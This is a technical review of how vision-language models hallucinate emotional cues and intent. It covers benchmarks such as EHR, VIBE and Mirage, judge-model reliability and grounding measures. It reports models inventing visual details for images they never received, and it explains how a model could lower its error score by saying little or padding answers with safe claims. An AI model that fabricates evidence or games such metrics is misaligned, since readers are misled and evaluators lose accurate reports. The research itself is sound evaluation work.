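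EmotionHallucer has two gaps that matter for explanations. Its falsified statements mostly contradict the material, whereas the tears in the station example are merely unsupported. The photograph doesn't show the woman's face, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a fair answer to "The woman has tears on her face." The test also measures whether a model rejects statements that people wrote. A model could do this well and still invent cues in its own explanations, so someone has to read those explanations to find out what it invents.

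### Splitting an answer into claims

Zeng and colleagues designed the Emotion Hallucination Rate (EHR) for answers in free text. It works like CHAIR but counts claims instead of objects. A language model, Qwen3, first splits the answer into separate claims, each of which someone could check without the others. Every claim then goes into one of six categories, which Zeng and colleagues call facets:

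- *Expression* covers the face.
- *Action* covers gestures and movements of the body.
- *Audio* covers tone of voice and other vocal signals, but not the words.
- *Instinct* covers immediate impressions of an emotion.
- *Logic* covers the steps that connect evidence to an emotion.
- *Conclusion* covers the overall verdict.

Expression, action and audio are facets of perception, and the other three are facets of psychological reasoning. A judge model then labels each claim as supported or unsupported. It compares claims about faces and bodies mainly with the visual evidence, and claims about reasoning with all the evidence and with the rest of the stated reasoning. The rate for any facet, or for all of them together, is

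EHR = unsupported claims / all claims

The table below shows how this might work for a longer answer about the woman on the bench. The last column gives labels that a careful judge could plausibly assign.

| Claim | Facet | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| She is sitting on a bench | Action | Yes |
| Her back is to the camera | Action | Yes |
| Her head is lowered | Action | Yes |
| Her brow is furrowed | Expression | No |
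| There are tears on her face | Expression | No |
| She seems sad at first glance | Instinct | Yes |
| Her tears show that the loss is recent | Logic | No |
| She is grieving | Conclusion | No |

Two of the five perception claims are unsupported (40%), as are two of the three psychological reasoning claims (67%). In total, four of the eight claims are unsupported (50%). This total is lower than the average of the two rates because there are more perception claims. A photograph has no sound, so the audio facet has no claims and doesn't affect the total.

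This is a clear improvement on the object tests. The brow and the tears count as errors even if the woman is grieving. The facet rates also show that the answer is right in everything it states about her body but wrong in everything about her face.

The method handles the other two faults less well. A misread cue could be counted under instinct or logic, depending on how the splitting model words the claim. Excess certainty has no facet of its own. If the judge decides that a lowered head is enough to support "She is grieving", the total drops from 50% to 37.5%, and the overconfident sentence counts as correct. Mood is also hard to classify, because the three perception facets cover faces, bodies and voices, and a claim about dim light or an empty platform doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

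### What 19 models got wrong

Zeng and colleagues applied EHR to 19 models that explained the emotions in 532 video clips. The models' inputs differed. For example, GPT-4o saw ten frames from each clip, and only some models heard the sound. The table shows ten of the models, with the lowest totals first.

| Model | Perception (%) | Psychological reasoning (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.1 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
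| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| InternVL | 9.9 | 19.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.4 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
| AffectGPT | 48.7 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| HumanOmni | 39.8 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 51.6 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| R1-Omni | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

The better models make most of their mistakes in reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B had an unsupported rate of 5.7% for perception and 18.9% for psychological reasoning, and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B had similar rates. Zeng and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not solve the problem. Weaker models usually have a higher unsupported rate for perception than for reasoning.

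The best models may describe what is visible well and interpret it badly, but their perception rates are also more trustworthy than their reasoning rates. A judge can check a raised eyebrow against the clip, but for "she feels betrayed" it has to compare one interpretation with another. Six of the seven models with the lowest totals have reasoning rates between 18% and 21%, although their perception rates range from 5.7% to 15.4%. Some of the claims counted in those reasoning rates could be reasonable interpretations that the judge did not share.

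The models specialised for emotion did badly, as they did in EmotionHallucer. For Emotion-LLaMA, 77.9% of claims about actions were unsupported. R1-Omni, much smaller than the others at half a billion parameters, had the highest total in the table. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often a model reached an unsupported conclusion after sound logic. The rate was 12.84% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 21.26% for AffectGPT and 53.44% for R1-Omni. They suggest that training on emotional material may teach a model to produce typical emotional phrases and weaken the connection between its reasoning and its conclusion.

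Of the 17 models that received video, all but GPT-4o had a higher error rate for body actions than for facial expressions. This might not hold for photographs, where there is no movement to describe and the face is often not visible.

A model's total rate of unsupported claims depends partly on what kinds of claims it makes. HumanOmni has a lower rate than AffectGPT for both perception and psychological reasoning, yet its total is slightly higher because more of its claims were about perception, where both models had higher rates. The published rates imply that perception made up about 58% of HumanOmni's claims, compared with roughly a quarter to a third of AffectGPT's. The mix of claims also lowers Emotion-LLaMA's total. More than half of its perception claims were unsupported, but perception made up only about 12% of its claims, so its total was 35.6%.

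Small differences between the rates mean little. SALMONN, another of the 19 models, received only sound and text, so its audio and perception rates should be identical, but the paper reports 38.0% for audio and 36.8% for perception. It also reports two slightly different sets of rates for AffectGPT.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Zeng and colleagues had three experts score 100 randomly chosen samples and compared their scores with the automatic ones. Agreement was good for such a subjective task, with a Pearson correlation of 0.84, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

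The correlations show that the judge and the experts tend to agree on which outputs are better or worse, but not that the error rates are right. A judge that found exactly half as many errors as the experts in every output would still correlate perfectly with them. Kappa is more informative because it measures agreement on the labels. If it refers to labels for single claims, and both the judge and the experts reject 20% of claims, chance agreement would be 68% and a kappa of 0.77 would mean that they agree on about 93%. They would disagree on the other 7%, which is larger than the perception rate of Qwen3-VL-8B. EHR can therefore separate Qwen3-VL from R1-Omni, but it probably can't rank models that are a point or two apart.

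A more serious concern is that the judges may favour related models. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3 as judges, and the five models with the lowest totals all belong to the Qwen family, including Qwen2.5-Omni itself. Related models may share errors, so if a model wrongly describes a neutral face as frowning, a related judge may make the same mistake and accept the claim. The Qwen models could also be better, since they are newer than most of the others, and InternVL, from a different developer, has a total only about a point higher than the last of the five. The correlation over 100 samples can't show which explanation is right, because it would stay high even if the judge were slightly more lenient towards related models.

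EmotionHallucer doesn't need a judge model, so it offers a partial check on EHR, and it ranks some of the same models differently. On its short videos, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 36.5% of the pairs and Qwen2.5-Omni 13.2%, but Qwen2.5-Omni is slightly ahead on EHR. The tests measure different skills, so both rankings could be right. However, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted about 83% of the falsified statements about those videos, and deciding whether such statements are true is very close to a judge model's task. A judge that accepted false statements this often would miss many invented cues and make every model look better than it is.

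The agreement with human experts is evidence that the habit is less severe in EHR, where the claims are shorter and Qwen3 also acts as a judge, but it isn't strong enough to remove the doubt. Repeating the comparison with judges from two or three unrelated developers, and reporting human agreement separately for each model family, would help much more than another overall correlation.

### Rates that reward saying little

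Even with a perfect judge, a model could lower its EHR without becoming more reliable. If its answer about the woman on the bench were only "She seems sad at first glance", it would contain one claim and no errors, for a rate of 0%. The model could also keep all four unsupported claims and add four safe ones, such as that she has a bag, the bag is at her feet, the platform is empty and it is dusk. If the judge counted these, the rate would fall from 50% to 33%, but the reader would still believe the unsupported claim about tears.

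Research on objects partly addresses this. *FADE* (2026) reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. *RVSD* (2026) uses a captioning test whose score combines coverage with a penalty for hallucination. How to weigh coverage against correctness depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired people in which some preferred fuller captions and others preferred more correct ones.

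Recall requires a list of everything the answer should have mentioned. Annotators can draw up such a list for objects, but they can hardly do so for the signs of grief, since good explanations may cite different ones. Zeng and colleagues report how well models name the emotions in a clip, and they use this to show that HMER, their method for reducing hallucinations, doesn't make models too cautious. But a model can name the right emotion without citing any evidence for it. A simple improvement would be to publish the number of supported claims in each facet next to the rate, so that readers could tell a model that makes ten supported claims and one unsupported claim from a model that makes a single safe one.

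A test can also produce the opposite error by demanding too much. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a facial emotion benchmark whose prompt requires exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that sees only three has to make up another 22, and each one counts against it if the experts rated that emotion zero. The paper measures the model's judgement by the probability it gives to "yes" for each emotion, then compares how well the model agrees with an expert to how well a second expert does. According to the paper's subtitle, the models move from below expert agreement to above it. The result concerns ratings of faces, so it doesn't carry over directly to written explanations. Still, a prompt that asks for a full account of someone's facial expression invites the same kind of invention when the photograph shows only the back of her head.

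### Newer evaluations

The most recent models in Zeng and colleagues' comparison are from 2025, and several are much older. Newer evaluations of emotion mostly don't count unsupported claims. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants on records of people's daily lives, includes GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B. The best models correctly classified events as positive, negative or neutral about 63% to 77% of the time. For mood labels, the highest F1 score over all 123 events was 41.1%, from Qwen3.6-27B working with images. These scores suggest that mood remains difficult for newer models, but they measure how well models choose labels, and a model can choose the wrong label without inventing anything.

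Studies disagree about how well models perceive emotion in images. In *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to tests that overlook plausible answers, use short lists of emotions and ignore context. If they are right, some answers counted as errors on such tests are defensible interpretations.

Other projects do collect evidence for emotions, often with the help of models. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) uses models that specialise in images or sound to extract emotional cues from a clip, and GPT-5.4 to evaluate those cues. The specialised models then re-examine the clip using GPT-5.4's comments, and GPT-5.4 combines the results into an explanation. This produces evidence cheaply, and the second pass may catch mistakes. It can also leave invented cues in the reference material, which would raise the score of any model that invents the same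 ones.

*InsightVQA* (2026) uses a model as an auditor to check answers for fabricated visual elements. Under its prompt, the auditor must treat the listed evidence as valid and fail an answer only for clear fabrications that appear in neither the image nor the evidence. The auditor therefore doesn't have to judge whether the woman on the bench is grieving or tired, but it should catch an answer that invents tears. If the listed evidence wrongly included tears, however, the auditor would have to accept them.

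## Do models fail to see the cue, to locate it or to interpret it?

When a judge rejects the claim "She is grieving", we learn that the model made an error but not why. The model may have missed the woman's lowered head, noticed it but been unable to locate it in the picture, or noticed and located it but still drawn the wrong conclusion. Better perception would help a model that misses the lowered head, but not one that interprets every lowered head as grief. Results on the Emotion Hallucination Rate are a hint that interpretation is the main weakness of the better models, since their claims about faces and bodies are more reliable than their psychological reasoning. A more direct way to find the cause is to give the model the answer to one step and test it on another.

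### When the cue is certainly there

Chakraborty and colleagues built VIBE so that a model could not fail by inventing a cue. Each item consists of a short clip, a cue that people have confirmed is in the clip, and two interpretations of that cue. For the clip of the man with tears in his eyes, the model is given the cue that he is smiling and must choose whether the smile is happy or sad.

The researchers started with more than 9,000 clips of conversations, each under four seconds long, from English and Chinese shows. InternVL2-26B, an open vision-language model, described the speaker in each clip at three levels of inference. Level 1 descriptions gave only the cues, Level 5 gave a full interpretation, and Level 3 fell in between. GPT-4o-mini then tried to name the speaker's emotion from the descriptions. It did poorly with Level 1 descriptions, and the later steps use only Levels 3 and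 5.

For VIBE, the researchers kept clips for which the predicted emotion was wrong whether it came from the clip itself, the Level 3 description or the Level 5 description. The mistake also had to be clear, such as joy in place of anger. GPT-4o split the descriptions of these clips into cues and interpretations. Two to four people then watched each clip and judged whether the cue was present and, if so, whether the interpretation was correct. A cue and its interpretation entered VIBE only if at least two annotators agreed on both points.

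Each item also needed a second option. If the annotators accepted the original interpretation, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to produce a wrong alternative; if the annotators rejected it, the alternative was a corrected version. About half of the alternatives simply negate the original. The dataset has 994 items from 433 clips.

Two people answered 100 items each and got 92.5% right. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, got 75.3%. All the models compared are small or old by now, so the gap may be narrower for current ones.

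The pattern behind the average is very lopsided. Chakraborty and colleagues report a separate percentage score for each way of producing the alternative, from which we can calculate that the original interpretation was right in 745 items and wrong in 249.

| Test-taker | Original right, 745 items (%) | Original wrong, 249 items (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 95 | 82 to 89 | 92.5 |
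| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 24.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 92.1 | 24.1 | 75.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 95.4 | 9.2 | 73.8 |
| A program that always keeps the original | 100 | 0 | 75.0 |

The best models did no better than a program that always chose the original interpretation without watching the clips. When the original interpretation was wrong, GPT-4o-mini did much worse than chance, while people still chose correctly more than 80% of the time.

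The models may be giving each cue its usual meaning, such as joy for a smile, and failing to revise it when they see the tears. But they might also prefer the wording of the original, or avoid negated statements. Avoiding negations can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini picked the correct alternative only 31.1% of the time when that alternative named another emotion instead of negating the first. VIBE is good evidence that these models rarely reject a wrong interpretation, but it doesn't show how much the clip influenced their answers.

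### Invented cues and misread cues

The same annotations give an estimate of how often InternVL2-26B's descriptions went wrong at each step. The annotators agreed on labels for more than 1,200 cues and marked 27.3% of them as hallucinated. They marked 27.5% of the remaining cues as misinterpreted, or 20.0% of the total.

By this count, invented cues were somewhat more common than misread ones. The paper nevertheless gives misinterpretation as the most common reason for wrong emotion labels, based on a further analysis that groups cues by type. Which error was more common depended on the type. InternVL2-26B often reported smiles that weren't there and also misread real ones, but it seldom invented leaning or upright postures and often misread real ones.

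The other 52.7% of cues were present and correctly interpreted, although they all came from clips where the model predicted the wrong emotion. Some of these cues were probably weak evidence of the emotion, and in other clips the emotion may have depended on the speaker's words. So an explanation can be accurate in every detail and still leave out the cue needed to identify the emotion.

These percentages are not general error rates, because they come from one model on clips that the researchers chose because it had failed on them. The figure for misreading is also the less certain of the two. Annotators agreed 74.5% of the time on whether a cue was present (chance would give 50%) and 52.8% of the time on whether the interpretation was right (chance would give 33%). Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.49 for cues and 0.29 for interpretations.

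### Pointing to the evidence

VIBE's annotators confirmed that each cue was in the clip, but the models did not have to show where. Chen and colleagues introduced a task that does require this, called Visual Opinion Mining. An "opinion" here is an attitude that someone visibly shows towards something, and annotators found 7,406 of them in 5,239 photographs. Each annotation records who holds the attitude, its target, the behaviour that expresses it, and its polarity (positive, negative or neutral). In one photograph, a woman looks worried about a man, which counts as negative. The annotators also drew boxes around the holder, the expressive behaviour and, if visible, the target.

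Four tests, or probes, give the model different amounts of help. The last column shows how Qwen3.8-27B did without any training on the task.

| Supplied with the image | The model must produce | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A box and its role in the opinion | A phrase describing what the box shows | 64.27 (average similarity to the annotators' phrase, out of 100) |
| A phrase and its role | A box | 48.03% of boxes correct |
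| A sentence stating the opinion | Phrases, polarity and boxes | 38.29% with everything correct |
| Nothing | Every opinion in the image, with boxes | F1 of 15.50 |

When the model receives only the image, its phrases count as correct if a text-comparison model rates them as similar enough to the annotators' phrases. By that standard alone, Qwen3.8-27B had an F1 of 61.24, the highest of the seven open models before training. Its F1 fell to 15.50 when the polarity also had to be right and the boxes had to fit. On a subset of 100 images, F1 fell from 57.08 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5, from 61.58 to 9.07 for Gemini-3.6-Flash, and from 62.07 to 10.92 for Qwen3.8-27B. The lower scores on this subset rest on few cases, as GPT-5.5 got everything right for 13 of the 160 annotated opinions and Gemini-3.6-Flash for 19.

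The boxes explain only part of the fall. When Qwen3.8-27B described an attitude acceptably, it chose the right polarity only 60.04% of the time. Requiring the right polarity would by itself cut its F1 from 61.24 to about 37, and the box requirement accounts for the rest of the fall. For GPT-5.5, the same step would cut F1 from 57.08 to about 32. Roughly half of the loss therefore comes from interpretation, although applying the box requirement first would change the split somewhat.

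Some of these polarity errors may be disagreements about labels. The annotators marked a woman who "looks worried about" a man as negative, but a speaker who "shows concern for" an audience as positive. The standard for matching phrases is also loose. "Smiling" counted as a match for "attentively engaging", so the score of 61.24 for describing attitudes is probably too high.

The probe that supplies a phrase and asks for a box best isolates the ability to locate a cue, because the model doesn't have to work out anyone's attitude. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes for each role. The rows for the two closed models cover only the 100-image subset, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

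| Model | Person | Target | Expressive cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.71 | 46.47 | 15.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.37 | 47.72 | 14.98 |
| Grounding DINO | 76.08 | 42.42 | 14.03 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.50 | 17.13 | 3.24 |
| GPT-5.5 (100 images) | 74.38 | 29.03 | 8.75 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash (100 images) | 68.13 | 30.97 | 10.00 |

Qwen3.5-9B finds four out of five people but fewer than one in six of the cues that show how they feel. Grounding DINO, a specialist model that only draws boxes around things described in a text, has the same problem, so the difficulty is not limited to models that also have to write explanations.

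### How box size affects the score

A box counts as correct if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the annotators' box is at least 0.5:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The same error in position lowers it much more for small boxes than for large ones. Suppose the model draws a box of the right size but 4 units too far to the right, where one unit is a hundredth of the image's width or height.

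- If the cue is 10 by 10 units, the boxes share 6 × 10 = 60 square units and together cover 100 + 100 − 60 = 140. The IoU is 0.43, and the box fails.
- If a person is 30 units wide and 60 high, the boxes share 26 × 60 = 1,560 square units and together cover 1,800 + 1,800 − 1,560 = 2,040. The IoU is 0.76, and the box passes easily.

Chen and colleagues make the same point with a formula. When a square box with sides of length *l* is shifted sideways by a distance *d*, the IoU is (*l* − *d*) / (*l* + *d*), so the box passes if *d* is at most a third of *l*. The median cue covers 2.0% of the image and the median person 17.7%. For squares of those sizes, the largest acceptable shifts are 4.7 and 14.0 units.

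Their analysis stops at this geometry, but a rough calculation suggests that box size could explain most of the gap. Assume that the boxes for cues and people are squares of their respective median sizes, and that Qwen3.5-9B draws boxes of the right size but with normally distributed position errors, equally spread for both. If 80.71% of its boxes for people pass, about 17% of its boxes for cues should pass, close to the actual 15.69%. Assuming equal spread probably overstates the effect of box size, because a model that can find a face would normally misplace a box around it by less than a box around a whole body.

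The same analysis suggests a cause besides size. For 22.4% of the opinions, the box for the cue is identical to the box for the person, as it should be when the cue is the posture of the whole body. If Qwen3.5-9B boxed these cues as reliably as it boxes people, it would score 0.224 × 80.71 = 18.1% even if it missed every other cue, but it scored 15.69% in total. These people may be harder to find than most, but the model probably also drew boxes around faces or hands where the annotators had marked the whole body.

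### What a wrong box proves

A model that fails to box a cue may still have based its description on that cue. VLMs like these write box coordinates as text, which is a different skill from noticing a smile. InternVL3.5-8B boxed only 9.50% of people correctly, but it had clearly not overlooked the rest. When the researchers marked regions for it, its phrases for them were about as good as Qwen3.8-27B's, and a single worked example in the prompt raised its score for boxing people to 63.55%. Scores also depend on reading the coordinates in the right order. Gemini-3.6-Flash appears to write vertical coordinates before horizontal ones, so the researchers had to read its boxes that way.

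Some failures are disagreements about where the evidence is. In a photograph of a man carefully examining fish in a container, Qwen3.5-9B boxed his face, while the annotators had marked his hands, so the IoU was 0. Either seems a reasonable place to look for signs of this. Reviewers checked many of the annotations, but no second annotator drew the boxes independently. It is therefore unclear how often two people would reach an IoU of 0.5 on the same cue, which makes 15.69% hard to judge.

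A correct box doesn't prove that a claim is grounded either. A model that says the woman on the bench has a furrowed brow could draw a perfect box around her head, even though the photograph doesn't show that her brow is furrowed. This limits what anyone can expect from training models to back their claims with boxes.

Showing the model where to look also solves only part of the problem. When Qwen3.8-27B was given the cue's box and asked to describe the cue, its phrases were closer to the annotators' for readable facial expressions (67.33) than for posture, gaze and other less explicit cues (63.63). After training on 100 images, both scores improved, but the gap grew from 3.70 points to 9.03. A failure to locate the cue can't explain this gap, because the model already had the location.

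### Do models read intent from the picture or from the words?

What people say often reveals their intent more clearly than how they look, so a model can do well on a test of intent while hardly using the picture. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, two collections of conversation clips with transcripts, where the task is to label each clip with an intent such as joking, taunting or apologising. Words alone can mislead, as when "I hate you too!" reads like criticism but the speaker's playful expression shows that it is a joke.

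Mistral-7B, a language model that received only the transcripts, had the highest score on MIntRec, 82.9%. The best system with access to picture and sound scored 72.8%. Differences in size and training explain some of that gap, but they don't affect a comparison within one model. The researchers tested GPT-4o with the transcript alone and then with six frames from the clip added. The frames changed its accuracy from 60.4% to 59.5% on MIntRec and from 42.1% to 41.8% on MIntRec2.0.

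Models ignore the picture partly because they usually don't need it to label the clips in MIntRec and MIntRec2.0. Mullick and colleagues tested smaller multimodal systems by blanking out different combinations of text, picture and sound, and looked for the smallest combination that gave the right label or came closest to it. Text alone was enough for 69.66% of MIntRec and 57.85% of MIntRec2.0, while the picture alone was enough for 3.60% of MIntRec and none of MIntRec2.0. People who judged a sample of the clips put the share that needs only text higher, at 82.46% and 80.63%.

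The researchers then removed the clips that text-only versions of three models could mostly label correctly. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MIntRec fell from 82.9% to 32.4% after this, but that proves little because the filter removed exactly the clips that suit a text-only model. The effect of adding frames is more informative. On the remaining clips, where the words were not enough, frames gave GPT-4o and Claude 3 modest help at best. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 44.9% to 52.9% on MIntRec and from 26.0% to 30.5% on MIntRec2.0. The first gain is about nine of 108 test clips and could be chance, but the second was measured on 891. For Claude 3, frames lowered accuracy on MIntRec from 34.3% to 29.6% and raised it slightly on MIntRec2.0.

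Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar result for emotion before they built VIBE. InternVL2-26B predicted the speaker's emotion slightly better from the transcript alone (an F1 of 0.493) than from the transcript and clip together (0.468).

Even without a transcript, a model can guess the answer from the wording of a question. *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asks why people in everyday videos act as they do and offers five answers to each question, so random guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 scored 54.59% without seeing the videos, slightly more than the 51.27% that VGT, a system built for questions about video, scored with them. People scored 78.49%. In one question, a child puts a spoon in his mouth, and a language model with no video correctly guessed that he wanted to eat.

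Li and colleagues also made the questions harder by replacing a wrong answer with a near copy of the right one, such as "to drive stroller" next to "to push stroller". With the most similar verbs, the accuracy of their best system, which combines GPT-4 with information from the video, fell from 64.81% to 59.65%. Human accuracy fell less, from 78.49% to 76.15%.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) has since reported accuracy of up to 80%, which matches human performance. The system proposes several possible goals and then selects the one that best fits the video. Its accuracy may reflect better use of the video, but GPT-4 could answer more than half of the questions without it, so the same system would also need to be tested without the video to show this.

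### Missed cues in newer models

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these shortcuts. It has 522 questions about images and silent videos, such as why a person stops running after a bus, and models must answer in their own words. The researchers kept only 15.1% of the questions they wrote, rejecting those that a close-up of the relevant area would settle and those whose answers reviewers disputed. This makes the benchmark a fair test of inferences that people agree on, but not of ambiguous scenes like the one on the station platform.

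People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6%. For the 110 questions about social understanding, the figures were 89.1% and 46.1%. Social understanding was the weakest of the four subject areas for 21 of the models. The questions required the picture, unlike those in the older intent tests. Without it, GPT-6-astra's overall score fell to 6.6%.

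Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attribute 53% to perception, 41% to "latent inference" (inferences about what the picture doesn't show) and 5% to reasoning. However, their latent inference category includes cases where the model missed a decisive visual cue, which make up 21% of all errors. If these also count as failures to see, such failures make up about three quarters of the errors.

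The most relevant questions here are those about people's beliefs, intentions and feelings. A missed cue caused 39% of the failures on these questions, misjudged intent caused 23%, and mistaking an object, a person or someone's role caused 22%. There were only 51 such questions, nearly all about videos, so these shares may not apply to photographs. Still, they suggest that newer models often misjudge people because they overlook evidence.

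The Emotion Hallucination Rate counts only what a model writes, which may explain why its results for the better models seem to conflict with this finding. If a model overlooks the tears on a smiling man's face and calls him happy, the omission adds no error to its perception score, but "he is happy" counts as an unsupported conclusion. Some apparent reasoning errors may therefore begin with a missed cue.

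If models miss cues, letting them look again should help. It did when Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents that could use tools to inspect the images and videos repeatedly. Across all subjects, failures caused by missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and those caused by mistaken objects or roles fell from 181 to 147. Accuracy on social questions rose by between 6.9 and 22.1 points.

The agents also did more work on each question, so the closer look may not explain all of the improvement. More reasoning without tools had mixed effects on the questions about beliefs, intentions and feelings. GPT-6-astra rose from 31% to 45% when its effort went from medium to maximum. Claude-Opus-5.5 stayed at 27% between medium and extra high effort, and Gemini-3.8-flash fell from 37% to 35% between medium and high.

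These scores measure whether the model reached the right answer, and they are of little use for judging the cues it cited. The judge model that graded the answers saw the question, a reference answer and a list of requirements, but not the picture, so it could easily accept a correct answer that cited an invented cue. GPT-6-astra produced such answers when it was given no picture. The few questions it got right mostly had two possible answers, and it chose one and made up visual details to support it.

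## Why do models describe cues that the image does not show?

When GPT-6-astra described a picture it had not received, the details could only have come from the question and its training. A model can draw on the same sources when it does receive a picture. Researchers can estimate how much the language prior contributed to a word by computing the word's probability with and without the image.

### "Tears" with and without the image

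Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, run a VLM normally and then again with the visual features set to zero. For each candidate word *w*, they compute the gap

Δ(w) = log p(w | image, text so far) − log p(w | no image, text so far)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has written "She is grieving, with", and that the probability of "tears" as the next word is 0.30 with the station photograph and 0.28 without it. The gap is log(0.30 / 0.28) = 0.07, so the photograph makes "tears" only 1.07 times as likely, and the model got the word almost entirely from the text. If "bench" had a probability of 0.40 with the photograph and 0.02 without it, its gap would be 3.0. The photograph would make "bench" 20 times as likely, so the model would have got that word from the picture.

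A gap near zero is a bad sign here, because a photograph of the back of someone's head should make the model less likely to mention tears. A model that used the photograph properly might lower the probability of "tears" to 0.01, for a gap of −3.3.

The probability is so high without the image because of the word "grieving". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) describes a model without an image as averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question. An emotion word changes which images those are. Suppose that 40% of the scenes the model associates with "She is grieving, with" contain tears, and that the next word is "tears" in 70% of those scenes and in no others. The probability of "tears" is then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. After "She is waiting, with", perhaps 2% of the scenes would contain tears, and the probability would be 0.02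 × 0.7 = 0.014.

The scenes in training data are also ones that somebody chose to photograph or describe. Writers probably mention tears more readily than a blank face, but Barrett and colleagues found that people usually feel an emotion without making the expected facial expression. A model that learns about grief from such material could easily overestimate how often grief is visible.

The gap is an imperfect measure of grounding. Both runs contain the word "grieving". If the woman's lowered head led the model to write that word, the image also affected "tears" indirectly, and the gap misses that effect. Removing the image can also disturb the model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on questions that need no image. LLaVA consistently did worse, so a VLM's probabilities without an image do not accurately reflect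 its language prior.

Zhao and colleagues found that, in LLaVA's descriptions of 30 ordinary photographs, the average gap fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second. For Shikra, another older VLM, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. Some of this decline may be harmless, because later words can rely on accurate words the model has already written. But it suggests that a cue near the end of a long explanation depends less on the picture than one near the beginning.

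The gap is only weakly associated with errors. If we pick one correct word and one invented object at random, the invented object has the smaller gap about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test covered objects and 7-billion-parameter models, so it is suggestive at best for emotional cues in current models. Some decoding methods nevertheless use gaps like this to correct answers as the model writes them.

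### When the surroundings suggest the cue

An image can also make a model more likely to report something the image does not show. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studied how an object's usual surroundings affect VLMs. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It reported a hydrant seven times as often in pictures of streets without one as in random pictures without one.

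The language prior can't be the only cause, because Hosseini and colleagues found the same kind of bias in the vision encoder alone. *SpurLens* tests only objects, but just as a street can lead a model to report a hydrant that isn't there, an empty platform at dusk might lead it to report tears. The image would then make the word "tears" much more likely, so the gap would be large and positive even though the tears were invented. A large gap therefore shows that the image influenced a word, but not that the image supports it.

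### What ignoring the image costs in training

During pretraining and instruction tuning, the penalty for each word of the training text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If a training caption continues with "tears", the penalty for the model in the example is −log 0.30 = 1.20 when it uses the image and −log 0.28 = 1.27 when it ignores it. The difference is 0.07, the same as the gap.

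Ahmed and colleagues work out the average difference between the best possible model and the best model that ignores images:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both Q and the image V. If the question nearly determines the answer, the two are almost equal, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image.

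They also point out that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one. They tested this by adding training examples that pair a question with a blank or wrong image and a response that declines to answer. They trained ten models this way, some more than once, and included some training on matching images to questions. On blank and wrong images, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

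This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. It isn't conclusive, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause, and the test used the same kinds of blank and wrong images as the training. Still, the missing examples of declining seem to matter more than the small penalty. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with a loss that penalises ignoring the image but includes no such examples, the rate stayed near its original level.

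None of this work concerns emotion. The station photograph is also a harder case than those studied, because it is the right image and isn't blank, but it doesn't show the part needed to support a claim about tears.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models describe images that do not exist. The researchers wrote 200 questions that assume a picture is present, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, bird species and licence plates, and sent the models the questions without any pictures. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

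On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed a handwritten apology from someone who was "just not strong enough". When the researchers added the common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models confidently described visual details 90% to 100% of the time, so the instruction evidently does not make a model check that the evidence exists.

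The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images in five categories, 200 times each, and its answers named diseases far more often than normal findings. Models may likewise invent tears more often than an unremarkable face, but none of the categories covered emotion, so this remains a guess.

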